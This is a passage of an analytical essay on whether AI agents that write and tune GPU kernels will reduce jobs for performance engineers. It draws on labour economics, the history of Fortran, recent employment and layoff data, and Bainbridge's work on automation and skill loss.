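NVIDIA's advert differs most from the traditional job. It requires experience with agents, but lists deep knowledge of low-level GPU code only as a way to "stand out from the crowd". The engineer would use agents to find and test improvements, then confirm the results by measuring them on real chips. OpenAI wants someone who still puts optimized kernels into production but also builds the tools, tests and training data that agents need. Its description is close to Hume's account, and both include debugging and validating what models produce.

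In April, AMD advertised for an engineer to apply the traditional skills to training large AI models. The engineer would design kernels, remove memory bottlenecks and mentor other engineers. But AMD has also developed GEAK, whose agents do much of this tuning. The advert may come from a team that had not adopted the agents, or its wording may be old. A company's adverts can therefore be a poor guide to how its engineers work.

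All three employers still want people who understand how a kernel uses the hardware, and none would accept experience with agents alone. The salaries don't show which skill is worth more. AMD offers more for hand-tuning than NVIDIA does for directing agents, but AMD's job is more senior. OpenAI's range is the highest, but its advert doesn't separate pay for kernel skills from pay for agent skills or for working at OpenAI.

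Three adverts are also too few to establish a trend, and there are no matching ones from 2023 for comparison. An advert lists what a manager hopes to find, which may differ from what the person hired can do or ends up doing. NVIDIA asks for at least six years' experience and AMD for someone who can mentor senior engineers, so neither advert is evidence about jobs for beginners. Most importantly, an advert doesn't give the size of the team. NVIDIA would need to fill this vacancy whether agents had let it take on twice as much optimization work or do the same work with half the people.

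## When cheaper low-level work means more engineers, and when fewer

Agents could let NVIDIA do twice as much optimization or employ half as many people, depending largely on how much demand for optimization grows as it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Companies seldom buy kernels from one another, so the price here is the cost of producing one, and the buyer is usually a manager who decides whether a kernel is worth the engineers' time.

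### From 100 hours to 20

Suppose a kernel takes 100 engineer-hours and automation cuts that to 20. If labour is the whole cost, the price falls fivefold. At an elasticity of e, companies then want 5^e times as many kernels. Each takes a fifth of the time, so total hours change by a factor of

5^e ÷ 5 = 5^(e − 1)

| Elasticity | Kernels wanted | Total engineer-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as many | 0.45 times as many |
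| 1 | 5 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times as many | 2.2 times as many |

When the elasticity of demand is above 1, cheaper kernels mean more work for engineers. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, suggests that cheaper code could create enough demand for custom software to require more engineers. Employment in software engineering as a whole has kept growing, although AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* cites a Federal Reserve study that found it grew more slowly than it would have without AI.

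Agents also use computing power, which changes the result. Suppose each kernel needs computing worth another 20 engineer-hours. It now costs the equivalent of 40 hours, so the price falls only 2.5-fold. At an elasticity of 1.5, companies want 2.5^1.5 ≈ 3.95 times as many kernels, and engineers work 3.95 × 20 ≈ 79 hours for every 100 they worked before. To keep their hours level, demand must rise fivefold:

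2.5^e = 5, so e = ln 5 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.76

With the same elasticity, the engineers' work more than doubles in the first case but falls by a fifth in the second. The computing costs here are assumed. At about $90 an hour, the bottom of NVIDIA's advertised salary range, 20 hours of an engineer's time costs $1,800. Costa and colleagues paid at most about $12 in model fees for a matrix multiplication, but a week-long search on expensive chips costs far more.

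### How many more kernels companies would want

Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity for kernels, but it depends on how quickly the savings shrink from a company's most heavily used kernels to its least used. Suppose a company tunes every kernel for which the savings are worth at least the engineers' time. Tuning the first kernel saves the equivalent of 1,000 engineer-hours, the second saves half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. If tuning takes 100 hours per kernel, ten kernels are worth tuning, and if it takes 20 hours, fifty are. Engineers work 1,000 hours in both cases, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1.

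If the savings shrink faster from one kernel to the next, engineers lose work. Suppose tuning the first kernel saves 10,000 hours, the second a quarter of that and the third a ninth. When tuning a kernel takes 100 hours of engineering, ten kernels are again worth tuning, for a total of 1,000 hours. When it takes 20 hours, only 22 kernels are worth tuning, and the total falls to 440 hours.

Some evidence suggests that the savings do shrink fast. Over 83% of Llama 8B's running time went to matrix multiplication, so speeding up everything else could save less than a fifth of that time. The extra fixes at Meta and the 14,000 models that AMD tuned suggest a lot of unmet demand for optimization, but they don't show that companies need more hours of engineering.

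In *Jevons Inversion*, davidsj objects that the Jevons argument usually assumes the same people will do the extra work. More steam engines had to burn more coal, but if agents can write kernels, producing more of them doesn't have to take more of engineers' time. Companies may use more computing power instead. Fortune (2026) raises a different doubt, that much of the demand may already have been met before the price fell. Its examples are cash machines, which did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and accounting software, which cut bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew.

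### New tasks

Engineers can also gain work that did not exist before. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks divided between people and machines. Automating a task lowers labour's share of the value produced, which they call the displacement effect. Automation can still raise the demand for workers if the product becomes cheaper and sales grow enough to give people more of the remaining tasks to do.

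The kernel example with computing costs shows both forces. At an elasticity of 1.5, companies spend 58% more on kernels, but engineers now receive half of the total spending instead of all of it, and the rest pays for computing. If spending was 100 before, it is now 158, and the engineers' half is 79, which matches the 79 hours calculated above.

New tasks in which people have an advantage, by contrast, always raise the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. For performance engineers, such tasks include building evaluators, extending verifiers like Volta and debugging what agents produce. In the example, this work would have to add about 21 hours for every 100 hours of the original tuning to keep employment from falling.

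Reinstatement has been large in the past. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles that did not exist in 1940. These figures don't track individuals, so the people who got the new jobs may not have been the ones who lost the old ones. The paper also warns that adjustment can take a generation.

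New tasks also don't appear at a fixed rate. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their study partly to faster automation of existing tasks and slower creation of new ones. In the model of rapid AI adoption in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), labour keeps its share of income only if new human tasks appear at least as fast as AI takes over old ones.

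People need a comparative advantage in a new task, so they can keep one that agents do better as long as the agents' computing time is worth more elsewhere. This protects engineers little when a search costs $12, about as much as eight minutes of their time. It protects them more when the work needs weeks of testing on scarce chips.

### Tedious work and expert work

The number of engineers also depends on which tasks machines take over. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson describe an occupation as a bundle of tasks and assume that each worker must be able to do every task in it that machines don't do. They also assume that anyone who can do a hard task can do all the easier ones. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

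If a machine takes over the easy tasks in a job, workers spend more of their time on the hard ones, which fewer people are qualified to do, and those who are qualified earn more. If it takes over the hardest tasks instead, more people can do the remaining work, and pay falls as they enter the occupation. Autor and Thompson illustrate the difference with two US clerical occupations that computers transformed.

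| | Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers mostly took over | Less expert tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | More expert tasks, such as comparing prices with official minimums |
| Jobs, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

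To test this more widely, they compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations. They scored a task as expert if its description used words specific to a particular field and rare in ordinary English. In occupations that lost their less expert tasks, pay generally rose and employment fell relative to other occupations, while the reverse happened in those that lost expert tasks.

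The number of tasks had a separate effect, since occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of bookkeepers may instead have fallen because higher productivity satisfied the demand for bookkeeping. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity above 1, which may not hold for kernels.

Kernel tuning is hard to classify because it is tedious and also requires expertise, and only the expertise matters in this framework. Timing 400 combinations of settings is tedious but takes little knowledge once someone has written the kernel, and Boehm's autotuner did it for him. It took a specialist to notice that an attention kernel would run faster if it rescaled its totals every time, until NVIDIA's agent found the same change. Autotuners therefore left engineers in much the same position as the bookkeepers, with the harder and scarcer work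 still to do, but agents are now taking over the hard tasks as well.

Automating part of the work would open the occupation to more people only if the remaining tasks are easier. The reviewer of Google's homomorphic encryption code needed the same knowledge as someone writing it. When review requires that much expertise, people without it still can't enter, and the existing specialists have fewer hours of work per kernel. But if good tests can replace reading the code, someone with a working knowledge of GPUs can direct the agents, as NVIDIA's job advert suggests. Some of Meta's researchers already use AMD's chips without mastering the hardware.

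Low-level engineering may split into two groups, which Autor and Thompson's model doesn't allow. A small group would build the tests and handle the bugs that agents can't fix, which fits Hume's account of the work at Anthropic. A much larger group of ordinary programmers would get their kernels from agents and earn no premium for it. An engineer whose main skill is tuning by hand would have to join the first group or compete with the second. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson make a similar point about the whole economy, where the same technology can make elite occupations harder to enter and others easier.

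### What happened after Fortran

Programmers went through something similar after IBM completed the Fortran compiler in April 1957. Fortran let scientists and engineers write formulas instead of machine instructions. Until then, almost all programmers had written machine code or a notation close to it. Backus, who led the IBM project, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that they saw this work as a creative art and that it also involved a lot of "detailed, repetitive planning".

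The economic case for Fortran was much the same as the case for kernel agents. A computer centre usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and debugging took between a quarter and half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging therefore made up as much as three quarters of the cost (half for programmers and a quarter for debugging time), and that share would grow as computers got cheaper.

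Most programmers did not believe a machine could write efficient code. Earlier automatic systems had made programs run five to ten times slower. Backus thought his compiler would be in serious danger of rejection if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, so his team put most of its effort into optimization. The compiler rearranged loops to avoid multiplications and decided which values should occupy the computer's three index registers, an early form of the register allocation that Google later used a neural network for. Its output included changes that "we would not have thought to make as programmers ourselves".

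*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The programmer found one mistake, corrected it and recompiled. He estimated that coding the job by hand would have taken three days, plus debugging, and that the program would not have run noticeably faster. If a day is eight hours, Fortran cut the coding time sixfold, slightly more than in the kernel example.

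In a 1976 talk transcribed by Mitchell (2022) in *Backus Priesthood*, Backus said programmers in the 1950s welcomed "simple mechanical aids to help them with their drudgery" but were hostile to systems that would let many more people program. Backus (1976), in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, compares them to a priesthood guarding its mysteries. Autor and Thompson's framework gives a less mocking explanation, in which experts gain when a machine takes over their drudgery and lose when it takes over the skill that keeps other people out.

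The number of programmers grew enormously. *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers* (Paschell and Willis, 1958), a report for the US Department of Labor, counted "several thousand". *Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974) put the 1970 figure at 176,500, plus 102,700 systems analysts, who worked out what a program should do. The exact numbers are doubtful, but no plausible error would turn this growth into a decline. *Enumerating full-time programmers* gave 180,000 for 1973, well below earlier estimates, and The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?* notes that the government began tracking the occupation only in 1972.

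According to Ensmenger (2003), in *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over*, an observer in 1967 counted at least 100,000 programmers and an immediate need for 50,000 more, and competition for programmers was also driving up salaries. Ensmenger argues that Fortran and its business counterpart, COBOL, raised programmers' status by freeing them for analysis and design, although people had hoped the languages would make skilled programmers unnecessary.

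It helped that coding was only part of the job. Ensmenger cites a 1965 estimate by the industry analyst Willis Ware that analysing and defining the problem took at least half of a project's hours. If coding took the other half and became six times faster, a 100-hour project would still take about 58 hours.

It is harder to find out what happened to people whose main skill was writing machine code. Paschell and Willis list coding clerks, who converted programmers' instructions into the machine's language, as a separate job, though many companies had their programmers do this work. By 1974, Critchlow and colleagues had no separate category for it. Ensmenger writes that companies had already begun to merge the two jobs during the 1950s, because coding took more skill than they had expected. Many coders presumably became programmers, but no figures show how many, or what happened to the rest.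 Growth in the occupation as a whole could easily hide losses among those who did not adapt.

The spread of computers, more than Fortran, caused the growth in programming jobs. The United States had about 1,000 computers in early 1958 and more than 100,000 by the early 1970s. The number of programmers per computer fell from several to fewer than two over the same period, so employment grew because computers multiplied far faster than programmers became more productive. Much of the growth was also outside scientific programming, Fortran's field. Paschell and Willis expected fewer openings there than in office work such as payroll and billing.

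### Where the comparison breaks down

The number of accelerators is also growing fast, and each new chip needs new kernels. This could sustain demand for performance engineers, as the spread of computers did for programmers. But cheaper programming let companies use computers for new tasks, whereas a faster kernel does the same calculation in less time. The value of tuning a kernel is limited because no kernel can run faster than the chip allows for a given method. Amazon's agents have already closed most of the gap to that limit on many benchmark problems, so further growth in tuning has to come from new models and new chips.

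Fortran also opened programming to scientists and engineers, most of whom were never counted as programmers in the statistics. Agents are now opening kernel writing to non-specialists in the same way. This is good for the newcomers, but it means that kernel writing can grow without adding jobs for kernel specialists.

Keypunch operators, who typed data onto punched cards, may be a better comparison for engineers who mainly tune by hand. There were 300,000 of them in 1970, more than in any other computer occupation. Critchlow and colleagues expected the number to fall to 235,000 by 1980, even as computers spread. Airline ticket agents, for example, had started entering data themselves at terminals while they sold tickets. Data entry continued as a small part of other people's jobs. Kernel engineers have much rarer skills than keypunch operators had, but a researcher who asks an AI agent for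 a kernel bypasses the specialist in the same way.

Fortran could not do the new tasks it created, and this is its most important difference from agents. It translated formulas, but people still had to decide what to calculate, write the statements and find their own mistakes. Agents write, test and repair code. They have also begun to build faster tests and fix the testing software, two of the tasks that were supposed to give engineers new work.

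In the kernel example, suppose agents take over most of the remaining work, so that each kernel needs only 2 hours of an engineer's time, plus the same computing as before, which costs as much as 20 hours of that time. The price falls about 4.5-fold from its original level. At an elasticity of 1.5, engineers' total hours fall from 100 to about 19. Engineers would keep all their work only if the elasticity reached about 2.6, because the computing cost limits how far the price can fall, while the engineering time per kernel shrinks to almost nothing.

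*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill any position with either a person or an AI worker. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, and reduced hiring accounts for more of the lost jobs than layoffs. At an elasticity of 4 or 8, it rises by less than one point. AI does about a third of the work in both cases, but firms grow enough to keep nearly everyone employed only at the higher elasticities. The simulation covers a whole labour market, so its thresholds don't apply directly to kernel work, but it does show how people can still lose jobs at an elasticity slightly above 1 when machines can also fill the new positions.

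## What the employment data show

No official statistic counts kernel or compiler engineers, so the employment evidence concerns software engineers in general. The nearest official category was a US one that has since been abandoned. *Software Developers, Systems Software* describes it as covering people who design operating systems, compilers and network software for uses ranging from medicine to the military. The current entry for the same code in O*NET, a US government database, is also titled *Software Developers, Systems Software* and lists only two broad replacements: software developers, and quality-assurance analysts and testers.

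The general figures could hide large changes in the specialists' employment. The United States has about 2.5 million software developers, so if 1,000 performance engineers lost their jobs, the total would fall by only 0.04%. Compared with the average developer, the specialists should be better protected by their experience and the spread of accelerators, but agents can also do more of their work because kernels are so easy to test. The general data are most useful for showing how employers react when machines take over programming, especially whether they dismiss people or stop hiring.

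### Payroll data by age

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, whose client companies employ over 26 million Americans. The study follows a fixed set of these companies, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by GPT-4's ratings of how much of the work a language model could affect, then compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

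Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no widespread loss of jobs. The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Compared with where it would be if it had kept pace, young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore lower by

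1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

About half of this 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so AI-exposed occupations did not lose 19% of their young workers. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Software developers belong to the most exposed group. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study every month, shows large declines in employment among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among the rest. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that, between late 2022 and 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20%, while employment of older developers at the same companies grew by 6% to 12%. Most performance engineers are probably in the age groups that grew, since employers tend to ask for years of experience.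 The exceptions are people like the graduates Anthropic found through its take-home test.

### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

In the ADP data, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. The employment gap between these occupations opened because companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs.

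In 2025, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found the same pattern within companies that had adopted AI. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), junior employment at these companies fell relative to senior employment, mainly because they hired juniors more slowly. Critics reply that any general hiring slowdown would have this effect. Suppose a company with 20 junior and 80 senior engineers stops hiring for two years. If ten juniors gain enough experience to count as senior, the company has half as many juniors without having decided that it needed fewer.

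Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general slowdown could hurt exposed occupations more, because many require a degree and so people enter them later. But they found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21. They also cite a California study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, so layoffs may matter in some places.

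Base pay has barely changed with exposure to AI. This is weak evidence about performance engineers, because base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which can make up much of an engineer's income at an AI company. Flat pay could also mean that salaries are slow to adjust, or that machines are taking over both easy and expert tasks, which would have opposite effects on pay that cancel out in Autor and Thompson's framework.

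How people use AI seems to matter more than how much they use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations in which people delegate whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude from those in which they collaborate with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in delegation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25. For workers over 40 the effect was close to zero, and collaboration was associated with slightly higher growth. Using a kernel agent counts as delegation, since an engineer can give it a goal and leave it to work for days.

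### Slower growth in coding jobs

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, use the government's monthly household survey to study coders of all ages. They define coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of American workers. Before ChatGPT, the number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year. Growth then slowed by 3.9 percentage points, to about 1%.

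Coders might have suffered only because they work in industries that were struggling. To check, Crane and Soto split the growth in coders' jobs into two parts:

growth in coders' jobs = average growth of the industries they work in + coders' growth relative to those industries

Suppose 60% of coders work in an industry that grows by 5% a year and the rest in one that doesn't grow. If coders kept their share of each industry, their number would grow by 3%. If it grows by only 1%, the missing two points are specific to coders. In the actual data, growth relative to coders' industries has been about three points a year lower since ChatGPT. Starting from 5.8 million coders, three years of this add up to

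5.8 million × (1 − 0.97³) ≈ 0.5 million

jobs that would otherwise have existed. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated half a million jobs. Many of these people will have found other work, possibly good work that still uses their coding skills, and the number of coders continued to grow.

The estimate is also sensitive to who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made their group of coders about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the results stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. The timing is uncertain. The gap widened most from the middle of 2024, which would fit a gradual response to AI, but a formal test puts the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test did not separate the end of the pandemic from the arrival of AI.

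Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, counts only software developers and finds that their number reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. This result is more positive than Crane and Soto's, but both can be right because Crane and Soto's group is broader and includes computer programmers, an official occupational category that has been shrinking for decades.

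Bessen attributes the growth to demand. Output per developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% before, but total software output grew faster, at about 9.3%. Because Bessen defines productivity as output divided by the number of developers, output can grow faster than productivity only if the number of developers rises. The comparison therefore shows that jobs grew but doesn't prove that cheaper software caused the growth, as the elasticity model requires.

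### Vacancies fell before agents improved

Vacancies react faster than employment. Crane and Soto note that US software postings on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023. The index in FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, which sets February 2020 at 100, was at 66 in early February 2025 and 72 on May 1, 2026. In June, Indeed Hiring Lab put software postings 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs had returned to theirs. Fortune (2026) reports that software postings rose by 14% in the year to April 2026 and that more than 47% of them mentioned AI.

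Most of the decline came before agents could do much engineering, and postings recovered while agents were improving quickly, which makes it hard to blame AI for the whole decline. But more postings may not mean more hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs that they are less serious about filling.

More job postings may not help beginners. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that large South Korean companies used to recruit new software engineers in yearly groups, but that leading technology companies have stopped and now hire experienced people as needed. Postings in the Korean IT sector fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% were for entry-level jobs.

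### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

Three other things affected software companies at about the same time. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made it more expensive to finance companies that were growing at a loss. Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* points out that no other industry hired as frantically in 2022 or cut back as sharply in 2024 and 2025. And from 2022, a change in US tax law made companies deduct the cost of developing software, including developers' salaries, over several years instead of all in the year they paid it.

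| Explanation | Check by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (gap for ages 22 to 25, most against least exposed jobs) | Check by Crane and Soto |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to rates changes the gap from 17.9 to 17.8 points | Coders lost ground relative to other workers in the same industries |
| Over-hiring | Leaving out technology firms changes it from 19.3 to 16.6 points | Same comparison; total employment in coding-heavy industries is about where their earlier growth would predict |
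| Tax change | Leaving out computer occupations changes it from 19.3 to 19.0 points | Coders' growth also slowed by about three points in industries that employ few of them |

The checks by Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that employment also declined for young workers outside technology, which makes a general cause such as AI more likely. The checks are less informative about software engineers, because a test that leaves out computer occupations can't show why employment fell for young developers in particular. Tax changes or over-hiring could still explain much of that decline. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates is also a poor fit for software, because it is based on rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected goods-producing industries.

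Crane and Soto examine coders directly. Their method removes anything that affects a whole industry equally, but a tax on developers' salaries could affect coders more than their colleagues and look just like an effect of AI. The slowdown in industries with few coders, where the tax change should matter less, is evidence against the tax explanation but doesn't settle the question. Studies of the tax change have reached different conclusions about whether companies cut their development spending at all.

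The payroll result weakens most when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. The gap for young workers then falls from 18 to 9 points. In a larger sample that goes back only to 2021, it falls from 19 to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

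Other checks support a role for AI. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining 13 points on the least exposed, and have since lost about 30. The end of that boom can explain 13 points of the fall but not the remaining 17. The decline was also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most. ADP's companies may not be typical, since their data show a gap of 13 points from 2022 to 2024, while a national survey shows 2. But the two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and many software engineers work in those sectors.

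Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, call their results descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much AI caused. According to the dashboard, with the fullest set of controls in an earlier version, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and other factors probably caused the declines before then. Most plausibly, AI has reduced the hiring of young developers since about 2024 and contributed little to the earlier collapse in vacancies.

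### What a count of AI layoffs measures

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month across all occupations (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that were never advertised and teams that shrink as people leave. The payroll data suggest these are the main ways AI affects jobs. Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

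The count can also be too high, because companies choose which cause to give for layoffs. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller teams possible. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist at Block reported "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. Snap cited AI when it laid off about 1,000 people in April, shortly after an activist investor had demanded lower costs. It cut 150 jobs of various kinds in its augmented-reality division, whereas automated coding would have affected programmers throughout the company. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but the chief executive said AI had nothing to do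 with the cuts.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble. They also cite layoff notices from New York, which has asked companies since March 2025 whether AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none said yes. By late May 2026, one company, Nespresso, had said yes. Its layoffs affected 46 workers, about 0.2% of the 25,000 covered by all the notices.

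Companies' incentives also bias the notices. A company may want to tell investors that AI has made it efficient but see no advantage in telling a state government that AI replaced its workers. The true share of layoffs due to AI probably lies between what companies tell investors and what they report to New York.

Another of their surveys is more ambiguous than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and 39% had made smaller ones, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. The survey shows that machines had not yet taken over most of this work. But engineers still lose their jobs when executives cut staff in anticipation of AI, and the company may not reverse the cuts if the AI disappoints. Companies can also cut jobs to fund AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, says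 the money for these jobs is going to AI even where AI isn't doing the work.

Challenger's monthly figures show how unstable such counts are. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 and for only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace people did not fall that sharply in five months, so the figures mostly reflect which companies announced cuts and how they explained them. Goldman's total is a sign that companies now find AI an acceptable reason for layoffs, but it doesn't measure how many people AI replaced, let alone how many of them were engineers.

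Goldman's wider analysis is more informative. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Goldman as saying in August that the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By December Goldman saw a drag on some technology jobs, and unemployment among young technology workers had risen above the rate for technology workers as a whole. Experienced people lose their jobs less often but may suffer more when they do. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are affected most and take about five weeks longer to find a new job.

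### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor think software engineers will keep their jobs even as agents improve. They divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. They argue that AI compresses only the execution, and that more capable models alone won't automate the other two parts.

A better model wouldn't remove the need for someone to make tradeoffs or take responsibility for changes in low-level software. For example, Chrome's developers had to choose between size and speed on high-end phones, and Together AI requires an engineer to approve every change.

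The opposing view is that as agents take on longer tasks, they will replace engineers. Bessen cites a widely read blog post in which Matt Shumer expects AI to become "a general substitute for cognitive work". More cautious institutions also forecast large job losses. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) reports that Goldman has raised its estimate and now says generative AI could displace over 9% of US jobs, though this covers the whole economy.

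The record of layoffs makes this view seem weaker than it is. A long task involves many decisions, so an agent that can work for a month has to make some of them itself. Amazon's kernel agents already chose which designs to try, and Anthropic's automated reviewer has begun to take over some of the delivery. Even if people keep making all the important decisions, most of them could lose their jobs, because one engineer can decide for dozens of agents.

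Steady employment so far is also a poor guide to what comes next. Much of the data covers years when models needed constant supervision. Crane and Soto add that hiring and firing are expensive, so a company that expects AI to replace some of its workers may first stop hiring and wait. Employment would then look stable for a while before it fell.

Vacancies rose as agents improved in 2025 and 2026, and the payroll data show more developers in the older age groups than in 2022. If agents' ability to complete longer tasks were already reducing the demand for engineers, vacancies and the employment of experienced developers should have fallen. The increases are good evidence against the prediction of mass layoffs in the near future. The widening gap for young workers doesn't favour either side, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to affect employment through slower hiring, and they accept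 that individual careers may be difficult.

Their claim that AI "won't" replace software engineers goes further than the evidence. They show that most reported AI layoffs had other causes, and they give a good reason why some work will remain for people, but they don't show how many people that work will need. Bessen is more careful. He says developers' jobs would fall if people stopped wanting more software, as they stopped wanting more cloth in the mid-twentieth century after a hundred years of growth, or if companies learned to produce software without human labour.

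Kernel tuning is closer to both conditions than most software, because the chip limits how much there is to gain and automatic tests do much of the checking. It also leaves little to decide, since the goal is usually just a faster kernel. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore little reassurance to an engineer who spends the day tuning. It applies better to Meta's engineers, who decided to use the MI350X's larger memory to process more examples at once. Tuning jobs could disappear while the total number of software developers reaches new records, and the official figures would not show the loss.

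## How new specialists learn when machines do the practice work

Tuning code by hand also trains the engineer. Boehm spent six weekends bringing one matrix multiplication close to cuBLAS's speed, and in doing so learned which memory reads the compiler would combine. Engineers rely on this kind of knowledge when they check kernels written by agents. If agents write the kernels from now on, people entering the field may never acquire it, and companies could run short of competent reviewers when the current ones retire. Employers are already hiring fewer young developers, which would make the shortage worse.

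### Bainbridge on automated plants

The argument is much older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) applied it to industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed in case something went wrong.

Skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a computer run an automated plant may handle it like a beginner. Operators take over only when something unusual has happened, which is when they need the most skill. They learn how the plant behaves only through use and feedback, and they will not remember much of what they learn in a classroom without practical exercises. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were depending on the skills of former manual operators, "which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining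 our skills?*, reports early signs of skill loss among physicians and software engineers who rely on AI.

Bainbridge also pointed out that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators may also lack the competence to monitor the computer. A company installs it because it does the job better than the operator, then gives the operator what Bainbridge called the "impossible task" of checking its decisions.

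The comparison with kernels is imperfect, because a plant operator may have seconds to react, while an engineer can study a faulty kernel for days. Nor does anyone have to watch an agent's search all weekend, since the evaluator tests every candidate. But at Together AI an engineer must approve every generated change, and someone who has approved two hundred good changes in a row is in much the same position as the operator filling in the log. *AI and the ironies of automation* makes a similar comparison for people who monitor agents in office work.

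Lack of knowledge may be a bigger problem for kernels than lack of attention, because a kernel can produce wrong results without any warning. Suppose a kernel adds up a row of numbers and keeps the running total in the standard 16-bit floating-point format. The next number after 2,048 in that format is 2,050, so adding 1 to 2,048 leaves 2,048. A row of 1,000 ones adds up correctly, but a row of 4,096 ones comes to 2,048, half the right answer. The program doesn't crash, and a test with only short rows will pass. In a language model, the error might only make some answers slightly worse, which users would probably blame on the model.

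An engineer who has written such sums knows to keep the total in 32 bits and to test long rows of positive numbers. Notes on a talk at the AI Engineer Code 2025 conference list other choices that take similar judgement, such as how much numerical difference to allow and how large to make the test inputs.

### Learning to program with and without AI

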